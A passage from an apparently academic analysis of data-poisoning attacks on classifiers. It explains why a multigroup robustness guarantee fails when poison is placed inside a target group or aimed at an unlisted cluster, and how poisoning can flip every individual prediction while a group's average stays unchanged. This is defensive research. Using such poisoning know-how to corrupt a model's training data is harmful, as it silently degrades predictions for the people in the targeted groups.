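Jagielski and colleagues' attacks put the poison inside the target group, where multigroup robustness offers little protection. If the attacker adds points with label 1 at a poisoning ratio of $\rho$, the group's average prediction may change by $2\rho$, even with $\lambda=0$. Once $\rho$ reaches 0.5, any change is possible. The adjustment can even make such an attack more effective. The false labels might have little effect on an ordinary model because similar groups have correct ones, but the adjustment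 moves the model's predictions towards the group's poisoned average.

The guarantee also covers only subpopulations on the developer's list. The list can be long, because the required number of examples grows only with the logarithm of its length, but an attacker may choose a cluster that is not on it. Listing many narrow groups doesn't help much if $\lambda$ is larger than each group's share of the population.

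Even for a listed group with clean data, the average prediction can stay the same while every individual prediction changes. Suppose half of a group's members have high incomes and half have low ones, and the model predicts all of them correctly. If poison in other groups makes the model reverse every prediction in this group, all of them become wrong, but the share predicted to have high incomes is still one half. Listing the two halves as separate groups would prevent this, but the developer would have to define them by their inputs, without knowing the incomes the model is supposed to predict.
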